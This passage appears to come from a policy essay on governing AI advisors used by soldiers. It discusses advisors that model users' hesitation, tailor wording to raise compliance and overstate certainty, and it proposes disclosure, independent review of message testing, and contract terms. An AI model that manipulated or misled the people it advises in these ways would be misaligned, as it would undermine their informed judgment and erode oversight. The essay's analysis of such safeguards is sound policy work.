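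The military could also tell soldiers that the advisor models them, what it estimates about them, and whether it uses those estimates to choose its wording. The EU's AI Act sets a civilian precedent by requiring organizations that use emotion-recognition systems to inform the people exposed to them. Applying disclosure to soldiers is an inference from the robot studies, in which deception depended on people not suspecting it. The Common Rule's test of what a reasonable person would want to know could help the military decide how much to disclose.

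However, disclosure might make the advisor less useful. Soldiers who know that it tracks their hesitation may hide that hesitation, which would make its estimates of them less accurate and its help less timely. Some may stop trusting honest advice. Unlike participants in a study, soldiers can't withdraw, so a notice could become a formality that protects the department more than the soldier. Disclosure would do more good if soldiers could also see the advisor's estimate of the facts, because they could then tell when its advice sounded more certain than that estimate justified.

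The gap between research and program evaluation needs its own rule. The department could require independent review whenever a fielded advisor tests different messages on its users to see which one raises compliance. This proposal is an inference from the exclusions in Instruction 3216.02. Developers would object that nearly every software update tests some change in wording, and that review would delay urgent fixes. A narrower rule could require review only if the versions differ in the facts they include or the certainty they express. The department could then change a font or shorten a sentence without approval, but the trial with the 400 airmen would need it.

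The department could write all of these requirements into its own contracts. The "any lawful use" language keeps suppliers from restricting the department, but it doesn't stop the department from demanding an honest product. The comparison test would fit naturally in the benchmarks for objectivity that Hegseth ordered. The Barrier Removal Board could waive requirements that exist only as policy for the sake of speed, but it can't waive section 980's requirement of consent, which Congress made law.
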